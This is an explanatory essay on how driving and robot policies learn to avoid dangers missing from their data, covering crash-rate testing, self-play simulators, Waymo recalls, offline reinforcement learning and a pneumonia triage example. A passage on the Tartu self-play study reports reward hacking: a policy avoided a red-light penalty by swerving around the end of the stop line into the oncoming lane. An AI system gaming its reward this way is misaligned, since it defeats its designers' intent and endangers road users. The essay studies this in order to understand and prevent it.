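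Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car being tested crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one in 100,000 trips, so a thousand ordinary simulated trips would almost certainly contain no crash. If the software instead forces a cut-in on half of the trips, a thousand trips produce about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, an apparent crash rate of 5%. But this makes cut-ins 5,000 times too common (0.5 against 0.0001), so each crash has to be counted as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 50 crashes then add up to 0.01 crashes in 1,000 trips, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

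In the main experiment, each test was 400 metres of two-lane highway. The simulated car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once in 310 in the trained traffic. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests in the trained traffic to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. That is about 2,100 times fewer tests, although crashes were about 20,000 times as common. The reduction is smaller than the increase in crashes because the weights vary a great deal from crash to crash, and a few crashes with large weights can strongly affect the estimate. Interfering with the traffic only at selected moments helps limit this variation, because a test's weight is a product over all its time steps.

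They also drove a real Lincoln sedan with open-source self-driving software around two test tracks in Michigan. The software received simulated cars as if they were on the track, so the Lincoln could "crash" into them without damage. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, it would have taken more than 20 million on each.

The rarity of crashes also made it hard to train the dangerous traffic. In nearly every time step, nothing the surrounding cars do could lead to a crash, so those steps add noise to the training and hardly any information. Feng and colleagues estimated how close each step was to a possible crash, deleted the harmless steps and joined the rest together. In one experiment, which trained the surrounding cars to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Standard reinforcement learning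 on the full data failed to learn to cause crashes, while training on the shortened data succeeded. In one of the resulting crashes, three cars worked together to box in the test car.

The method gives an unbiased estimate only if q is above zero for every sequence of events that could lead to a crash in reality. Suppose the car in the example also crashes on black ice once in 100,000 trips, and the simulator has no ice. Its true crash rate is then two in 100,000, but the estimate stays at one in 100,000 no matter how many tests the simulator runs. Feng and colleagues' simulator varied the traffic and road shape but not the weather, which they left as a possible extension.

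P must also be accurate, and it comes from logs. If dangerous cut-ins happen twice as often as the recordings suggest, the car's crash rate will be twice the estimate. This error is much smaller than the one a missing hazard can cause, because engineers can check the frequency of cut-ins against more recordings.

### Learning to drive without a log

A team at Apple trained a driving policy without any driving logs. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which up to 150 road users share a town and one neural network drives them all. This is self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. At first the drivers all go off the road and crash. As the network improves, so does the traffic around each driver, which *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a later driving simulator, calls an automatic curriculum.

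One full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, compared with sixty days in ChauffeurNet's log. The run takes less than ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

The reward has nine terms. Three mainly reward reaching waypoints, keeping to the lane and moving forward. The other six penalize collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing the line at a red light and taking up time. Collisions at high speed incur a larger penalty.

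If every driver had the same priorities, traffic would soon become polite and predictable, so the software draws most of the weights at random for each driver. Some drivers hardly mind a collision, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Up to 5% of drivers also lose sight of other vehicles from time to time, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. A log of competent driving leaves out such drivers. Each driver knows its own weights but not anyone else's, so it can't rely on the car ahead being sensible.

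Even here, most of the data is uninformative. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded about 80% of it and kept the moments in which an action was clearly better or worse than the network had predicted. This filtering, much like Feng's deletion of harmless moments, more than doubled the speed of training.

Until this month, nobody outside a company had an open version that performed as well. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released one on 3 December in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (2026). The car-parts maker Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University developed it together, and it can run the original training recipe on one graphics processor instead of eight. Charraut and colleagues compare it with other planners on two sets of closed-loop tests, both scored out of 100. NuPlan starts from recorded scenes in four cities, and longest6 uses long routes in the CARLA simulator.

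| Planner | How it works | nuPlan, other cars react | nuPlan, other cars follow the recording | CARLA longest6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 | – | 92 |
| OpenGigaflow | Self-play | 91.8 | 87.5 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.1 | 92.8 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 | 89.6 | – |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 76.1 | 84.6 | – |
| PlanT | Imitation | – | – | 81 |

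The first nuPlan column is strong evidence for self-play. Both self-play policies beat the imitators by at least nine points without having trained on any human driving. The advantage disappears when the other cars follow the recording, perhaps because a policy then benefits from being where the human driver was. A hand-written set of rules also does about as well as self-play, or better. The CARLA result is a little less impressive than it looks, because both self-play policies trained on CARLA's towns.

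Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran a long test in which their policy drove among copies of itself. It averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. OpenGigaflow averages about 680,000 kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. For human drivers in the US, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison isn't fair. For the long test of GIGAFLOW, they reduced the random disturbances and set every driver to put safety first. The policy also receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. Charraut and colleagues point out that their figure for OpenGigaflow comes from familiar towns and familiar drivers, so it doesn't show how the policy would cope with new ones.

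When crashes are this rare, some of the remaining ones are artifacts of the simulator or its data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues spent much effort watching videos of simulated accidents and found many programming errors. Most of the remaining off-road events came from gaps between neighbouring lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide. In the benchmark built on Waymo's recordings, their policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They judged that it could have avoided five of these, and attributed the rest to other simulated cars or to scenes that started with a collision in progress.

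### Drivers who learned only from each other

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW, with less success, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. Their better-performing model was a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, trained on only 57 years of simulated driving, and scored 23 on the longest6 benchmark.

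Red-light violations caused much of the low score. The training software represented each light as a coloured line across the lane leading into the junction, and penalised any car that touched the line while it was red. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and going round the end of the line. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a good score in a way the designer didn't intend. Reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues examined. Most of the others came from a mismatch between their rule for red lights and CARLA's. GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights, although as far as they could tell it modelled the lights in nearly the same way.

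The policy also ignored give-way lines. In 63 test scenes, two copies of it approached a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and one on a side road. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, when the car on the side road should have. Hiding the lines from both cars changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had developed their own convention for which car goes first, and it works as long as every other car on the road runs the same policy.

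The policy worked less well among CARLA's rule-following cars. It would pull out to overtake when another car was oncoming, then both would brake and neither would give way. Two of its 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. It stopped for pedestrians waiting at crosswalks 39% of the time.

Human recordings can supply conventions of this kind, and it may not take many. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports an at-fault collision rate of 28.9% for self-play policies trained on 100 maps without human driving data and tested among rule-based cars. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate to 16.8%, though three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Self-play generates its own traffic but not its own roads, and adding maps had a larger effect than adding human driving. Without any human data,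 the rate fell from 42.8% with ten maps to 3.8% with 50,000.

Most self-play also trains policies without camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining it with simulators that generate them, and comma.ai has used a video-generating network to show that a policy can learn to steer in such a simulator. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead uses a simulator, Gigapixel, that draws simplified views from the driver's position quickly enough for self-play. The policy learns from these views with a method based on DAgger. Images solve only part of the problem of rare hazards, though. A generated flood can teach a policy what deep water looks like, but the simulator must also correctly model what happens to a car that drives into it.

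Some developers add a separate check on the policy's plans before the vehicle acts on them. PlusAI (2026), which makes software for self-driving trucks, says its system, trained through self-play, proposes several paths, which a safety layer then screens for collisions and other basic faults. The company gives no failure rates in its description. Such a check can catch a bad plan for a familiar danger, but someone still has to decide which faults it looks for.

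### Deep water and closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so they must handle any hazard on the road themselves. Two recalls in 2026 involved hazards that they handled badly.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt.

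Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles that had the affected software and could drive without a human. It had restricted them on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May.

The car noticed the water, and a gap in the driving log could explain why it kept going. Careful drivers slow down for puddles and turn back from floods, so their records would contain many examples of slowing for water and very few of what happens in deep water. A policy that copied them might well slow down and carry on. But the accident isn't evidence for or against this explanation, because the filing leaves the space for the cause blank and has no information on how Waymo trained the software.

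The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), the company called the problem "an area of improvement" and said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily.

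Here too the space for the cause is blank, but the description of the defect is more informative. According to that description, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, and sometimes did both. Better recognition of cones wouldn't have been enough in the cases where priorities were the problem. Waymo's update changed both recognition and priorities, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. Every affected car had the new software by 29 June.

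Seven cars in a fleet can make the same mistake on the same day because they share software and therefore its gaps. We wouldn't expect this from seven human drivers, whose experience has different gaps. A single flooded car led to the recall of thousands because they all run the same software.

Overall crash rates are a poor way to find such gaps. Feng and colleagues put the rate for average US drivers at 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 19 in 10 million miles. Suppose a fleet matches that rate in ordinary driving and meets one flooded high-speed road every 10 million miles. If its cars drive into the water every time, the total rises from 19 to 20, which would be too small a change to distinguish from random yearly variation. The recall filings show that the cars mishandled these hazards, but they give no mileage, so they don't establish whether the cars are more or less dangerous overall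 than human drivers.

### Can a simulator contain a danger that nobody put there?

A simulator, like ChauffeurNet's invented swerves, contains only the dangers that its makers or its data supply. This is the usual objection to training in simulation, and Feng's condition that q must be above zero is a precise form of the same objection applied to testing.

Self-play partly addresses this problem. Nobody scripted the scenes in GIGAFLOW, yet its drivers learned to merge from several blocked lanes into one, get around an accident and avoid a car cutting in. Thousands of other drivers with conflicting priorities kept creating these situations. A designer listing dangerous scenarios would have thought of some of them, but probably not most of the combinations. The benchmark results suggest that the skills carry over to cars that behave differently and to streets copied from real cities.

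But the combinations in GIGAFLOW all use the same few elements: lanes, road edges, stop lines, traffic lights and rectangular road users. It represents every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle, so a row of cones across a lane would be a row of very small parked cars, and any gap wide enough to drive through would be ordinary road. The reward has no term for entering a closed lane, and the simulator has no way to represent a flood. More self-play would make the policy better at dealing with other drivers but teach it nothing about floods.

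The Tartu team ran into the same limit with friction. In their early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real tyre could hold, because nothing in the simulator stopped them. Sisask and colleagues then capped grip at a level that varied from car to car, so that a car entering a bend too fast would run wide and the policy could learn about it.

Self-play can produce situations that its designers didn't foresee, as long as the simulator already includes their physical causes. Floods and road closures have to be added separately, and a company with cars on the road may not add them until after an accident. Waymo first responded to the San Antonio flood by keeping its cars off roads where water was likely, rather than by teaching them about water. That works only as well as the company can predict which roads those are.

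## Offline learners trained on wrong rewards, and when staying near the data is safe

The remedies so far all add something to the log, such as invented swerves, simulated crashes or other drivers' mistakes. A designer could instead try to keep the policy to situations the log covers, so that it never reaches the dangers the log leaves out. According to the implicit caution hypothesis, this can happen without anyone planning it. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which many of the learners had no useful goal.

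Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. For most of these policies, they replaced the true reward in the log with one of three wrong ones:

- zero for every step
- a random number between 0 and 1 for every step
- the true reward with its sign reversed

One of the test robots was the hopper, a simulated single leg that earns a point for every step it stays upright and more for moving forward quickly. A run ends when the hopper falls, or after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues used a log from a half-trained policy whose runs lasted 457 steps on average. From this log, an algorithm called ATAC learned to stay upright for 808 steps when trained with the true reward, and for almost all 1,000 when trained with any of the wrong ones.

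The reversed reward penalised the hopper for staying up and for moving forward, so a robot trained by trial and error would probably have learned to fall over. But ATAC's hopper scored 91.5 when trained on this reward and 84.8 when trained on the true one, on a scale where an untrained policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. A behaviour clone scored 53.3 and fell after 541 steps.

### How pessimism becomes a constraint

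The explanation lies in the learner's pessimism, which works in four steps:

1. The log contains rewards only for the situations and actions it covers. Everywhere else, the reward could be anything.
2. A pessimistic learner looks for a policy that does well even if everything outside the log is terrible.
3. The value of an action includes its later consequences. A common action still gets a low value if it leads, ten steps later, to a situation where the log has no continuation.
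4. If the assumed outcome is bad enough, no reward inside the log can make up for it. The learner then keeps to policies that stay within the log's support for the whole run.

In effect, as Li and colleagues prove, the learner solves a constrained problem:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here π is the policy and r is the reward in the log, whether right or wrong. The cost c(s, a) is 1 if the log never contains action a in situation s, and 0 if it does. V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected totals of r and c when π is in control, with later steps counting for less. Because c is never negative, V_c(π) can be zero only if the policy never leaves the support, so the learner gets the highest score it can without doing anything the log doesn't cover.

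Nobody writes this constraint into the algorithm. Li and colleagues call the resulting behaviour a survival instinct, although the policy avoids leaving the data whether or not leaving it is dangerous.

The reward now affects only the choice among policies that satisfy the constraint. If all of those policies are good, a wrong reward does little harm. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. In the extreme case, the log comes from a single optimal policy, so a learned policy can stay within the logged data only by doing what that policy did.

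### A small world with lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a five-by-five grid. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has 20 steps to reach a key. It earns +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step. The log contains 100 identical runs that take the best route to the key and 400 identical runs that touch lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until step 20.

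Behaviour cloning copies the most common action, so where the routes split, it followed the 400 runs that go into the lava and scored −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, scored 0.92, the best possible result, with the true reward and all three wrong ones.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. It subtracts β/√n from the value of an action that the log contains n times, where β sets the degree of pessimism. If the log contains no action for a situation, PEVI gives that situation a very low floor value. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere, β is 0.1 and the bad runs touch lava after five steps:

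- **Going to the key:** The log covers all 20 steps. Each costs at most 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so the route is worth at least −0.2.
- **Going to the lava:** Five steps cost at most 0.1/√400 = 0.005 each, or 0.025 in total. Then the recording ends. With 15 steps left, Li and colleagues' formula gives a floor of −0.1 × 15 − 1 = −2.5, so the route is worth about −2.5.

PEVI therefore goes to the key. With the reversed reward, touching lava earns 1 point and reaching the key loses 1 point, but the floor drops to −3.5. The lava route is again worth about −2.5 and the key route about −1.1, so PEVI still goes to the key.

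Li and colleagues call this pattern, in which longer runs are better, a length bias, and the result depends on it. If the 400 bad runs had continued to step 20 after touching the lava, the log would cover that route too, with a total penalty of at most 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. With a reward of zero everywhere, PEVI would then choose the lava route because it is more common.

The comparison also puts cloning at a slight disadvantage, since four fifths of the log shows the wrong thing to do. Without the lava runs, the clone would have copied the other 100 and reached the key. Records of competent people are usually more like those 100 runs.

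### When the reward mattered

The main tests used three simulated robots from D4RL, which *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes as the most widely used benchmark in the field. Besides the hopper, there was walker2d, which has two legs and can also fall, and halfcheetah, whose runs always last 1,000 steps. "Medium" logs come from a half-trained policy, "expert" logs from a nearly optimal one, and "medium-replay" logs from many policies at different stages of training. "Medium-expert" logs mix medium and expert data. These are the scores for ATAC:

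| Log | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
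| Halfcheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The reward made little difference on the expert logs, as the theory predicts. It also made little difference on the hopper's medium log, where a run's score was almost proportional to its length. On halfcheetah's non-expert logs, where a run's length carries no information, learners trained on the wrong rewards did no better than copying, and some did much worse.

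The medium-replay logs are the most interesting for safety. They contain many ways of staying upright, some of them useless, and policies trained on them scored much lower without the true reward. But the hopper still stayed up for more than 900 steps with every wrong reward, even though the runs in its log averaged only 197 steps.

Trained on this log with the reversed reward, another pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0. Standing still for the whole run would score about 31 under the benchmark's formula, so the policy had probably learned to stand still. That is the right behavior in the constrained problem, where moving forward loses points and falling is not allowed.

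Some of 15 robot-arm tasks gave similar results. In one task that involved pushing an object, ATAC succeeded 48% of the time with either the true reward or a zero reward, compared with 19% for cloning. These results depended on a change to the simulator, which originally ran for 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeded. Li and colleagues ended a run when the arm reached its goal and marked the goal as a place where the arm could stay forever, so successful runs counted as the longest.

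For each log and each reward, they also tried up to four degrees of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. An engineer with only a log and a wrong reward couldn't do that. Even with this help, the chosen setting sometimes did badly. On one hopper log with random rewards, PSPI scored 101.1 during tuning but only 58.8 in the final test, and the hopper fell after 546 steps on average instead of 925.

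### Two algorithms that needed to see the falls

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular algorithm, also lowers the value of actions outside the log. But on walker2d's medium log it scored only 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the three wrong rewards, compared with 81.4 with the true one. It failed similarly on every other walker2d log except the expert one.

The wrong rewards may not be to blame. For the hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues had also deleted the final step of each run that ended in a fall, so the agents with wrong rewards never saw a fall happen. To separate the two changes, they deleted the falls but kept the true reward. On walker2d's medium log, this is how many steps each policy then stayed upright:

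| Algorithm | Trained with the falls | Trained without the falls |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 977 | 990 |
| PSPI | 989 | 992 |
| IQL | 930 | 517 |
| CQL | 991 | 130 |

ATAC and PSPI, for which Li and colleagues prove that the constraint holds, did as well without the falls in the log. IQL, another popular algorithm, did much worse, and CQL almost stopped working. Li and colleagues suspect that training CQL and IQL becomes unstable when the log contains no final steps.

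All four algorithms in this table were safe when the log included falls. Only two were still safe without them, and nobody could have predicted which two from the results with falls. The word "conservative" in an algorithm's name is little help either.

### What the theorem guarantees

The safety result has three main conditions:

- The log covers only safe situations.
- At least one safe policy can operate without ever leaving the log's support.
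- The learner is sufficiently pessimistic.

If the log is large enough, the learned policy will then, with high probability, visit only safe situations, whatever reward the log contains. The people or programs that produced the log need not have acted safely, because someone can delete the unsafe situations afterwards.

The exact bound is weaker than this summary suggests. It has the form

(1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the policy has left the support by step t) ≤ ι

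where the sum runs over all steps t, and ι shrinks as the learner becomes more pessimistic and the log grows. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less. If a policy always leaves the support at step T, the left side works out to γ^T. With γ = 0.99, the value Li and colleagues used for the hopper, a policy that left the data at step 500 of every run would give 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A bound of 1% would therefore allow a policy that always leaves the data halfway through a 1,000-step run.

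The theorem also assumes that the log is a fair sample of what each action leads to, and deleting bad outcomes can break this assumption. Suppose one in a hundred overtakes on a blind bend ends in a collision, and someone removes the collisions from the log. The log still has 99 clean overtakes for every collision removed, so it covers overtaking well and pessimism does not discourage it. The deletion does less damage when an action always has the same result, because removing its bad outcomes then removes the action too.

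### Deleting every costly step

Li and colleagues tested the safety result on 16 logs from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a simple robot or a car has to press buttons, drive in circles, reach goals or push objects. Some steps carry a safety cost. The researchers deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared the results with those of the best specialised safe-learning method for each task, which had the full log, including the costs.

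| Method | Tasks over the cost limit, out of 16 | Cost in the four circle tasks, where the limit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC without the costly steps | 7 | 2.8 to 6.0 |
| PSPI without the costly steps | 10 | 2.4 to 6.0 |
| Best specialised method for each task | 9 | 0.7 to 2.5 |

Li and colleagues describe the results as comparable to the specialised methods, with generally low costs except in the circle tasks. This is a fair comparison between methods, but ATAC also exceeded the cost limit in three tasks outside the circle tasks, and PSPI did so in six, mostly by small amounts.

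The limit is also generous. A cost of 1 on this scale is a total of about 34 over a run, and the best result for either algorithm was 0.51, or about 17. So even the safest policy repeatedly did things that never appear in the cleaned log, though a reader would expect otherwise from the phrase "visits only safe situations."

Li and colleagues think the circle logs may just be difficult, since the specialised methods struggled with them too. Another possible reason is that deleting a costly step leaves the steps just before and after it in the log. A neural network trained on both sides of a narrow gap may well treat the gap as if the data covered it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a learner that is pessimistic enough, and a real network may not be.

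### What an early ending gives away

The hopper and lava logs contain some information about failures. Li and colleagues deleted the fall, but a recording that stops after 300 steps still shows where it happened. In the grid world, the learner avoided the lava only because the recordings stopped there.

Some real logs contain the same information. If a safety driver takes over and the recording stops, the early ending marks a situation to avoid. Li and colleagues expect a length bias wherever people interrupt runs like this, even if the recorded policy is poor. Logs lack these early endings if they record only experts who never go near the danger, or if someone has deleted the failed runs.

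Records can also end for reasons unrelated to failure. A driving log stops when the driver parks at home, and a pessimistic learner that treated this ending as a failure would learn to avoid parking. Someone has to label which endings are failures and which are successes or just the end of a shift, and those labels are themselves a small amount of failure data.

The algorithm must also use the information properly. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a method for training robots to reach goals by trial and error. The method takes into account which places a run reached, but not how long the run lasted. They measured the surviving share of a run's future as 1 − γᴸ, where L is the number of steps before the failure. With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.10 for a run that fails after 10 steps and 0.99 for one that lasts 500. The original method counted both runs equally,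 so it gave the short one about ten times too much weight relative to the long one, and its robots often reached the goal and then fell over. Correcting the weights considerably increased the time robots spent at the goal in nine of 12 tasks. The correction used only the fact that a run had ended in failure.

### Once the policy is outside

The theorem shows that the policy is unlikely to leave the data, but it doesn't cover how the policy behaves if it does. In the grid world, PEVI gives every action the same floor value in any situation missing from the log, so it has no basis for choosing between them. A policy can therefore be cautious inside the data and still be brittle outside it.

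A gust of wind or a worn tyre may push a policy away from the data, or a run may start in a situation the log doesn't cover. The theorem doesn't apply in these cases, because it assumes that the world behaves as it did in the log and that runs start in the same range of situations. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) notes that offline reinforcement learning has no mechanism for recovering when this happens.

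Its remedy is a separate recovery policy, which relies on an estimate of how densely the demonstrations cover each region. The policy moves the robot in the direction where that density rises fastest, until the robot is back in a region the demonstrations cover well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) describes a related approach, in which a model trained on the log predicts where each action leads, and training favours actions whose predicted result lies among the logged situations.

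Both methods help only if the way back to the data is safe, and the log has no information about that. The direction in which the density rises fastest could lead across the lava. A prediction model trained on the log is also least reliable outside the logged data, where the recovery takes place.

### When the data point the wrong way

Staying near the data can also be wrong. Li and colleagues warn that if a log is biased against the behaviour the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce that behaviour. Suppose every driver in a log speeds past a certain school. The log then has no examples of driving slowly there, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner will speed too, however large the penalty. Li and colleagues also warn that, for the same reason, relabelling the rewards may not remove gender or racial bias.

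More varied data would help with the school, but it can also make the policies depend on having the right reward, as it did on the medium-replay logs. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that variety helped in scheduling problems. A conservative learner did well with data from random schedules, while narrow data left it unable to distinguish bad choices from ones that nobody had tried. The advantage of the random data shrank or reversed when the log lacked complete runs or the reward didn't match the objective.

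Later papers use both halves of the result. A proof in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), which studies logs where only some steps have a reward, relies on PEVI's pessimism to keep the policy within what the data cover. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the three wrong rewards to screen datasets. If an algorithm does well on a log with wrong rewards, that log can't be used to test whether a method has learned the right reward.

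The same screening would be useful for safety claims. Li and colleagues propose dividing the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst result with a wrong reward. Taking 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the hopper's medium log and 1.7 for halfcheetah's. A high number means good behaviour comes largely from the log, so a policy's success on that log is weak evidence that its designers chose the right reward.

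### Working out the limits from safe behaviour

A policy that stays near safe data also avoids harmless actions that nobody happened to take. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer the real limits using only records of people who stayed within them.

If a driver in a hurry goes around a field instead of straight across it, the field is probably off limits. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove a version of this in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. If an expert's run has the highest score of all safe runs, any alternative with a higher score must break a limit somewhere. Otherwise the expert's run wouldn't be the best safe one.

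Their method uses this to invent the missing failures:

1. A model learns from the expert's recordings how the system moves.
2. Software takes a short stretch of a recording and adds random changes to the expert's controls.
3. The model predicts where the altered controls would lead. The software adds up the reward along the way and an estimate of what the rest of the run would earn.
4. If the total is higher than the expert's, the software labels the altered stretch as unsafe.
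5. A neural network learns a boundary with the expert's situations on one side and the invented unsafe ones on the other.

ChauffeurNet also trained its driving model on invented failures, but its software could check a map for other cars and the edge of the road. The offline learners in this section don't require anyone to know the hazards in advance.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71. ICSDICE, another method, averaged 0.43, even though it also trained on runs that could break the limits. A planner that used the learned areas to find routes spent 4% to 9% of the time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. That is still a lot for a safety limit, though some of it came from the controller cutting corners as it followed the routes. Even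 with the true map, the figure reached 6% in one maze.

They also tested five simulated robots with hidden limits, training a policy only on steps that were safe under the inferred limits. Violations fell by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. A four-legged robot, for example, broke its limit in about 3 of every 1,000 steps instead of 88. The policy also earned more reward in two of the five tasks, but the other three involved some trade-off between reward and safety.

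When the form of the limit was known in advance, one expert run was enough to estimate its position. For halfcheetah, the estimated wall was at −2.98 and the true wall at −3. For a four-legged robot, the estimate was −2.05, and the true wall was again at −3. This error was on the safe side, since it kept the robot almost a metre further from the wall than necessary, if the simulator's units are metres. ICSDICE put the same wall at −3.99, which would let the robot go through the true one.

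*DEMONSTRATE* (2025), which turns spoken-language tasks into robot movements, applies the same reasoning. It simulates random controls and labels a run as unsafe if it would have scored better on the task objective than the safe demonstration. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) instead alternates between training a policy to maximise the reward within the current estimate of the limits and training a classifier to tell the situations that policy visits from the ones the expert visited. Situations that only the policy visits become suspect. The method then uses the resulting limits to train a safety filter.

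All of this depends on knowing what the expert wanted. Zhang and colleagues' main method requires the reward in advance, and their proof applies only if the expert got the best possible result. Real people take detours out of habit or because they like the view. The relief valve that operators never opened raised the same problem. The method also relies on a learned model of how the system moves, and Zhang and colleagues list the model's accuracy away from the demonstrations as a limitation. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut the expert didn't take would earn more reward, the method will forbid something harmless.

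A proof in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a more basic limit. If an action offers no more reward than what the expert did, the expert's behaviour is consistent with any safety cost for that action. Safe records can therefore reveal only the dangers that someone had a reason to approach. For example, a driving log can reveal a cliff beside a shortcut, because drivers give up time to avoid it. The same log would contain no sign of a cliff in a direction nobody wants to go, even though a car could still skid over it.

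Some methods therefore use a few bad examples. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from a few runs that people have marked as undesirable and many unmarked ones. *OSIL* (2026) uses undesirable runs to estimate how likely people are to reject a given behaviour. Neither needs anyone to identify which step in a run was dangerous. Both papers argue that undesirable runs are often available, which is more plausible for a warehouse robot that drops boxes than for a chemical plant.

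## Pneumonia triage: when good treatment hides the danger

In one set of records covering 14,199 American pneumonia patients, 1,542 died, or about 11%. But the records lacked the deaths that mattered most for deciding who needed a hospital bed, because doctors had recognised the danger and prevented them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs far less. The records came from 78 hospitals and listed 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and any history of asthma. The project's researchers trained several kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

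### The asthma rule

One method produced a list of if-then rules that anyone could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was surprising because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia.

Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing, so they probably seek help sooner. Hospitals then admitted most of them, often straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that fewer of them died. This explanation rests on the doctors' judgement, and neither account gives the asthmatics' death rate.

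An insurer could safely use this prediction to estimate costs, since asthmatics will go on receiving the same care. But a triage policy based on it would send home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, including asthmatics, and so take away the care that had made their risk low.

### Two different risks

The invented figures below show how this happens.

| Group | Patients | Risk of death if sent home | Risk with the care they received | Deaths in the record |
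|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 30% | 5% (intensive care) | 50 |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 12% | 10% (ordinary ward) | 900 |

The record has no information about the risk at home, because everyone in it went to hospital. A model trained on it correctly learns that asthmatics die half as often as other patients. If a hospital then sends the asthmatics home, 300 of them die instead of 50.

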